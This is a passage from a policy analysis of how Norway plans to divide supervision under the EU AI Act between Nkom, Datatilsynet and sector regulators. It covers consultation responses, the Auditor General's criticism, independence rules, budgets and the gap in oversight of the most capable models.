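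Nav also supports Nkom and shares TEK Norge's worry about uneven practice. But it wants the ministry to explain what coordination involves and to consider letting Nkom instruct the sector supervisors. Nav thinks Nkom should be able to settle doubtful cases and decide how to apply the rules. It also asks for a deadline for evaluating the arrangement, which is firmer than DFØ's advice to revisit it.

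A power to instruct would make the coordinator more effective but would blur the division of responsibility between ministers. If Nkom could tell Finanstilsynet how to handle a case, it would be less clear whether the finance minister or the digitalisation minister was responsible for the result. A power limited to interpreting the AI Act would interfere less with that division but would still need a basis in law.

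Supporters of the plan can also point to the EU's harmonised technical standards. Companies that follow them are presumed to meet the corresponding requirements in the AI Act, so regulators would often check systems against the same documents, with less room to interpret the requirements differently. This will help only when the standards are ready, and Nav says it has made little use of such standards so far.

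Sectors could still decide appeals differently, because DFØ recommended that appeals follow each sector's existing route at first. It suggested that a new appeals board for Nkom's decisions could build AI expertise and help other boards with difficult cases. Nav agrees with keeping the existing routes for now but wants the experts brought together.

The lawyers' union, Juristforbundet, also wants a clear coordinator and is positive towards Nkom, with reservations. These four responses come from a regulator, a large public user of technology, an industry group and a professional association, so support for Nkom extended beyond business. But they are only four of nearly 150 responses, and three of the four organisations want clearer roles or a stronger Nkom than the government proposed.

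### Step four: promotion and supervision stay apart

The last part of the argument concerns Digdir, which promotes AI through AI Norway. Its shared digital services will probably contain AI, so Digdir would have to follow the AI Act itself. If it were also the coordinating authority, another agency might have to inspect its products while taking its advice on how to inspect. Norway has previously moved petroleum safety and civil aviation supervision into bodies of their own, mainly to avoid mixing such roles.

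The separation is not complete, though, because Nkom is also supposed to encourage innovation, and it will both help companies in the AI sandbox and supervise the market. DFØ replies that all regulators advise and inspect, and that they can limit the conflict between the two roles by explaining the rules instead of telling a company what to do. This will be harder in a sandbox, where companies come for detailed advice on a particular system. TEK Norge therefore wants a clear organisational division between guidance and sanctions.

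Another objection is that Digdir and Nkom answer to the same minister, who wants Norway to use more AI. The AI Act requires supervisors to be independent and impartial, but it does not demand the "complete" independence that the GDPR does. DFØ concludes that Norwegian product regulators are already independent enough, and Nav agrees that Nkom can remain under state control if its professional judgement is sufficiently independent. This reading of the law is plausible, but DFØ rejected Datatilsynet partly because others might doubt its neutrality, and people could also doubt Nkom's if the minister were eager to see a particular AI project succeed.

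Denmark made the opposite choice. In Digitaliseringsministeriet's *Svar på spørgsmål fra Lisbeth Bech-Nielsen (SF) stillet den 31. maj 2024* (2024), the minister, Marie Bjerre, confirmed that the Agency for Digital Government would be Denmark's coordinating authority and contact point. Several other authorities would also supervise AI, so the Danish plan had the same two levels as Norway's. DFØ knew about the Danish choice and accepted that an agency running digital services may understand the technology better, but noted that the Danish agency already had more supervisory work than Digdir.

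It is not yet clear how well Denmark's choice works. In 2025 its government presented a bill on supervising prohibited AI practices to the parliament, Folketinget, and planned to deal with high-risk systems later. A further bill on supervision lapsed because of the March 2026 election, according to B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026). When the AI Act's transparency rules took effect that August, Denmark had still not settled which authorities would supervise them. The Danish ministry expected to reintroduce the bill as soon as possible in the next parliamentary year.

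## The case that oversight is fragmented, and the points in dispute

Some critics of the Norwegian plan doubt that Nkom is strong or independent enough to coordinate. Others, including Nkom, doubt that a dozen or more regulators can each learn enough about AI. An older criticism comes from the state's auditors, who believe the ministry left too much of the work on AI to each sector.

### The Auditor General's criticism

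Norway's Office of the Auditor General (Riksrevisjonen) concluded in *Bruk av kunstig intelligens i staten* (2024) that coordination of AI work in the public sector was deficient. It had written to about 200 state bodies and companies about their use of AI from 2018 to 2023. More than 100 people in 66 of them answered a survey on just under 200 AI systems. The auditors also read allocation letters, interviewed ministries and agencies, and closely studied four projects at the tax administration, the labour inspectorate (Arbeidstilsynet), the state pension fund and St. Olavs hospital.

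Fewer than half of the bodies had any experience with AI, even though the auditors used a broad definition that included simple software robots. The four projects had done little testing for bias, and none had analysed whether its system worked equally well for different groups of people. Staff assumed it was enough to apply the same calculation to everyone and have a human make the final decision.

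Much of the evidence on coordination concerns the ministry. It told Riksrevisjonen that it had completed or started most of the 51 measures in the 2020 AI strategy, but it had never evaluated them systematically and had no overview of how the state used AI. Digdir's only assignment under the strategy was to write a guide to responsible AI, and the auditors found little concrete advice in it. Only five state projects had taken part in Datatilsynet's sandbox since it opened. A working group of ministries had existed since 2018, but the auditors found it hard to see that the ministry had used it for anything except exchanging information.

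The ministry replied that each sector is responsible for its own use of AI and that the ministry can mainly help with guidance. Riksrevisjonen accepted that agencies must decide for themselves whether AI suits their work. But it thought the ministry could not leave each agency to deal with shared problems, such as poor data and unclear privacy rules, on its own.

Riksrevisjonen graded the situation "not satisfactory", the mildest of its three levels of criticism. The audit covered the use of AI, not its supervision, so it cannot show whether Nkom will succeed as coordinator. It is still relevant because the ministry had relied on meetings and guidance to coordinate sectors it could not instruct, and Nkom may have to do the same.

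The period the auditors examined also ended just before the digitalisation ministry opened. In her August 2024 reply, Tung wrote that the government had created the ministry because it had seen many of the same weaknesses. She promised better-coordinated guidance and aimed to have a national structure for enforcing the AI Act by 2026.

The government has since done more on guidance, through AI Norway and the joint portal, than on enforcement, which has to wait for the law. Responsibility for AI is also still divided by sector.

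### Doubts about Nkom

The lawyers' union, Juristforbundet, is unsure whether Nkom can manage all its tasks with its present resources now that the threat situation has changed. It asked the ministry to consider other models for supervision before presenting the bill, and to work out what these would cost and how many lawyers who understand technology they would need.

Another union, Parat, questions giving Nkom the role alone and proposes a separate "algorithm supervisor" for AI, according to Juristforbundet. Such a body could develop deeper expertise than a telecoms regulator with many other duties.

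DFØ (2024) had already advised against a new coordinating body. That advice is a good answer to Parat if it only wants a different coordinator, but a weaker one if the new body would also take over most of the supervision. DFØ never examined that option in depth, and it might cost less than building up expertise in many places.

The legal researchers who responded were much less critical. In *Høringssvar - utkast til ny lov om kunstig intelligens* (2025), Arnesen, Baste and colleagues, most of them at the University of Oslo, saw no obvious problems with the proposed division. They pointed out that Finland had also given its transport and communications agency a central role, as the contact point under the AI Act. But they asked for clear routines, such as written agreements or a network of supervisors, so that authorities tell each other about inspections and avoid doing the same work twice.

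They were more worried about how anyone would learn what the rules mean. Courts can take many years to settle unclear points, and much of what companies and assessors learn when certifying high-risk systems will not be public. In the meantime, companies would have to rely heavily on the supervisors' interpretations, so disagreements between supervisors could last a long time.

### Doubts about having many supervisors

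In its consultation response, Nkom (2025) questions a central part of the model it is supposed to coordinate. Article 70 of the AI Act requires supervisors to have permanent access to enough staff who understand AI, data, privacy, cybersecurity, fundamental rights, health and safety risks, and the relevant standards and laws. Nkom doubts that many agencies can realistically or efficiently build up this expertise. It suggests gathering more of it at Nkom, especially at first.

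Recruitment is part of the problem, because the more authorities there are that need AI specialists, the more they compete with one another to hire them. Nkom also warns that it could end up coordinating sector supervisors that are responsible for inspections but lack the staff to carry them out. Nkom could then advise them on how to inspect but couldn't make the inspections happen.

Nkom would gain staff and influence if the ministry followed this advice, but DFØ, which had no such stake, raised the same doubt about expertise. Nkom also acknowledges that sector supervisors know their industries and already have legitimacy there. It accepts that the existing regulators should be responsible for AI in products such as toys and medical devices, but is open to more centralisation if those regulators want it.

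Nkom objects to part of the plan for approving the independent firms that will check some high-risk systems. It agrees that Norsk akkreditering should assess the firms, but wants one authority to make all the appointments instead of having each sector authority appoint firms. Two Norwegian authorities already share this job under the EU's directive on electromagnetic compatibility, and a firm that wants approval in both authorities' fields must send two applications and then two reports every year. AI could involve many more authorities, even though Norsk akkreditering would already have done the technical assessment. Nkom's proposal seems sensible, since it would reduce paperwork without taking any inspections away from the sectors.

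In its *Høringssvar til KI-loven* (2025), the equality and anti-discrimination ombud (Likestillings- og diskrimineringsombudet) welcomes the law as a major step forward that could help prevent and uncover discrimination. But it worries that the AI Act relies heavily on companies checking and certifying themselves, and that supervision may be insufficient. Norway cannot change the reliance on self-certification by choosing another coordinator. That reliance makes capable supervisors more important, because many high-risk systems will go on sale without any outside body examining them first.

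### Who should supervise what

The ministry's 2025 draft would assign most of the Annex III areas to Nkom, so supervision of these uses would be less scattered than one might expect from the long list of regulators.

| High-risk use in Annex III | Supervisor in the 2025 draft | Other bodies that Arnesen and colleagues suggest involving |
|---|---|---|
| Police, migration and border control, courts and democratic processes | Datatilsynet | None |
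| Systems used by regulated financial firms | Finanstilsynet | None |
| Education | Nkom | NOKUT, which oversees quality in higher education, or the Directorate for Education and Training |
| Recruitment and management of workers | Nkom | Arbeidstilsynet or the Discrimination Tribunal |
| Critical infrastructure and other essential services, including public benefits | Nkom | None |

Nkom thinks that having one supervisor for most of these areas, as the draft proposes, could make practice more uniform. But it points out that it has not traditionally supervised schools, working life or social services, and that nobody knows yet what expertise the work will require. It asked the ministry to reconsider the question after hearing from the other candidates.

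The researchers suggest giving the specialist bodies a role without necessarily making them supervisors. The AI Act already requires a market surveillance authority to inform the bodies that protect fundamental rights when it finds risks to those rights. In the recruitment example, Nkom could inspect the tool and bring in the Discrimination Tribunal or Arbeidstilsynet. This works only if everyone knows which bodies are involved. Forbrukerrådet (2025), the Consumer Council, asked the ministry to name both the supervisors and the rights bodies quickly.

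The ministry has since asked for more advice. In Digitaliserings- og forvaltningsdepartementet's *Supplerende tildelingsbrev til DFØ 2026* (2026), dated 11 May, it asks DFØ to recommend who should supervise the prohibited practices in Article 5, the transparency duties in Article 50 and the high-risk uses in Annex III. DFØ must also broadly describe the costs and administrative consequences. The final deadline is January 2027.

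The new assignment is narrower than the first. The ministry does not ask DFØ to compare candidates for coordinator again or to reconsider the supervision of AI in products. But the three parts DFØ must examine cover most of what a job applicant, a pupil or someone deceived by a deepfake would complain about, so the critics were right that this part of the plan was unfinished.

The ministry set aside up to NOK 100,000 for the work. In the same letter, it gave DFØ up to NOK 900,000 for a study on coordinating public procurement. DFØ can use its own staff, but with this budget the review will probably be short. The timetable is also tight because the government wants to present its bill in spring 2027. If DFØ recommends giving a sector supervisor a large new task, another ministry may have to approve and fund it within a few months.

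Articles 5 and 50 are difficult to assign because neither belongs to one sector. A ban on reading employees' emotions concerns both working life and privacy, while a duty to label deepfakes concerns the media, advertising and elections. One possible solution is to follow Norway's plan for the Digital Services Act, in which DFD made Nkom the coordinator and gave the media authority, Datatilsynet and the consumer authority responsibility for their own fields. DFØ could recommend a similar division, which would use existing expertise but involve more authorities.

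The letter of May 2026 also gives DFØ the job of evaluating how the state organises its equality work, including the ombud and the Discrimination Tribunal. DFØ could therefore be recommending tasks for bodies that might help with discrimination cases while their roles are under review.

Reorganising the supervisors would not close every gap. Arnesen and colleagues note that the AI Act's right to an explanation covers most Annex III uses but not AI in products such as medical devices. A patient diagnosed with the help of AI might therefore lack a right that a rejected job applicant would have. The researchers think the Council of Europe's AI convention requires more, and that the ministry was wrong to assume the AI law would satisfy it.

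### Independence

Article 70 of the AI Act sets a general standard of independence for regulators, and Article 74(8) sets a stricter one for oversight of AI in policing, border control, the courts and democratic processes. A country must assign oversight of these uses either to its data protection authority or to another body that meets the conditions in Articles 41 to 44 of the EU's data protection directive for the police. Such a body must act with complete independence, take no instructions from anyone, and control its own staff and budget.

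Nkom does not meet the stricter standard today, but the ministry's starting point is that Datatilsynet should supervise these uses, and Nkom agrees. This also limits Nkom's potential power as coordinator. Even if the Storting allowed Nkom to instruct sector supervisors, as Nav suggested, Nkom could not tell Datatilsynet how to decide a case about police software.

How much of this will apply in Norway is less certain. Nkom supports giving Datatilsynet the task only if these parts of Annex III count as relevant to the EEA Agreement. According to Arnesen and colleagues, the ministry considers justice and home affairs to be outside the Agreement, and concluded that several rules on police use of AI would therefore not automatically apply. These include the restrictions on live facial recognition in public places and the ban on predicting crime solely from a person's profile.

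The ministry sees no need for new bans, because the Norwegian police already have no legal authority to use such systems. The researchers largely agree that current law gives similar protection, but recommend writing the bans into Norwegian law to make the limits clear. They also warn that "law enforcement" is vague, and that some administrative agencies may think the term covers their work. For instance, an office that uses AI to look for benefit fraud might argue that it is enforcing the law. How the term is interpreted could affect which rules apply and whether Nkom or Datatilsynet is the supervisor.

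For all other uses, the ministry and Nkom think the general standard in Article 70 is enough, but Forbrukerrådet insists that both the supervisor and the body that hears appeals must be independent. Arnesen and colleagues mention that Luxembourg put more weight on independence by choosing its data protection authority, but they don't recommend that Norway do the same.

Appeals are less disputed. The ministry does not think a ministry should hear appeals against AI supervisors' decisions, and Nkom agrees. Appeals could instead go to a planned appeals board for electronic communications. That would stop a minister from reversing a decision on appeal, but not from influencing priorities or budgets beforehand. A rule against ministerial instructions in individual AI cases would also help, since it would address part of this problem without requiring a new agency.

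### Staff and money

The critics' best evidence concerns capacity. The extra NOK 2.6 million that Nkom received in 2025 was less than 1% of the NOK 276 million it had for running costs, according to the figures in DFD's letter. The money was for preparation, so the amount does not show how much Nkom will get once it has cases to handle. But Nkom needs some specialists before the law comes into force, and recruiting them takes time.

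In the presentation *Norges KI-tilsyn*, Eckhoff, a senior adviser at Nkom, lists recruiting AI specialists and unclear boundaries with other supervisors among the possible challenges. Eckhoff says Nkom is changing from a traditional telecoms regulator to an "internet authority", and that this will require new groups of experts and long-term funding. Nkom plans to work with the University of Agder and others, which may help it recruit on the south coast.

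Nkom wants to concentrate on guidance and information rather than fines in the first phase, which could reduce the initial pressure. This would give companies time to learn the rules, but a right to complain would do little for someone harmed by an AI system if the supervisor rarely acted on complaints.

For Datatilsynet, the growing number of complaints is a more immediate problem. Mehammer (2026) reported in *KI-genererte klager presser Datatilsynet* that AI had wholly or partly written nearly half of the complaints in December 2025. The agency has less time for other tasks as a result of the increase, and the AI sandbox and the new supervision of the police and courts would add to its work. Datatilsynet cannot simply treat the new complaints as a nuisance, because some may be justified ones that people previously would not have managed to write.

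In October 2026 the government proposed NOK 120 million for AI in the 2027 budget. TEK Norge's chief executive, Øyvind Husby, called this too little for the government's ambitions (Jørgenrud, 2026, *Tek Norge om statsbudsjettet*). He praised the extra money for AI Norway but criticised the lack of funding for digital change in private companies. His criticism concerns support for business and does not show that the supervisors would be short of money.

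The total is about twice DFØ's estimate of the annual cost of supervision and the sandbox. But the money is for AI in general, and the government also wants to expand AI Norway. For the supervision plan, the total matters less than the amount that reaches Nkom, Datatilsynet and the sector supervisors, and other ministries would have to provide part of that amount.

### The most capable AI models

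The division of work is least developed for the safety of the most capable general-purpose models. None of the tasks the ministry gave Nkom in June 2025 specifically concerns these models. Datatilsynet can act if a developer breaks the GDPR, but not because a model might help someone carry out a cyberattack. AI Norway would get money to evaluate models in 2027, but it can only give advice.

The AI law would do little to change this, and the EEA countries still have to negotiate who will supervise the models' developers. Nkom expects to deal with such models indirectly. If a company adapts a language model for recruitment, for example, it must meet the high-risk requirements, and Nkom could inspect the resulting system. The inspection would not cover the model's other capabilities.

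This is partly reasonable for a small country, because the leading developers make few of their decisions in Norway and a Norwegian regulator would have little influence over them on its own. But the state needs someone to judge how new models could affect Norwegian hospitals, power companies and security services, and to decide who acts if a model causes serious harm.

The new strategy for AI and AI safety could assign this responsibility. In October 2026 the government was still collecting views and had recently met with experts and organisations, Urke reported. It also plans to use their suggestions to follow up an international appeal on AI by Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb. Morten Goodwin, an AI professor at the University of Agder, welcomed Norway's initiative for international control of AI. Within Norway, AI Norway is the obvious candidate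 for technical evaluation because of its proposed safety budget. But if it found a dangerous model, another authority would have to act on the finding, and the present plan does not give any authority that job.
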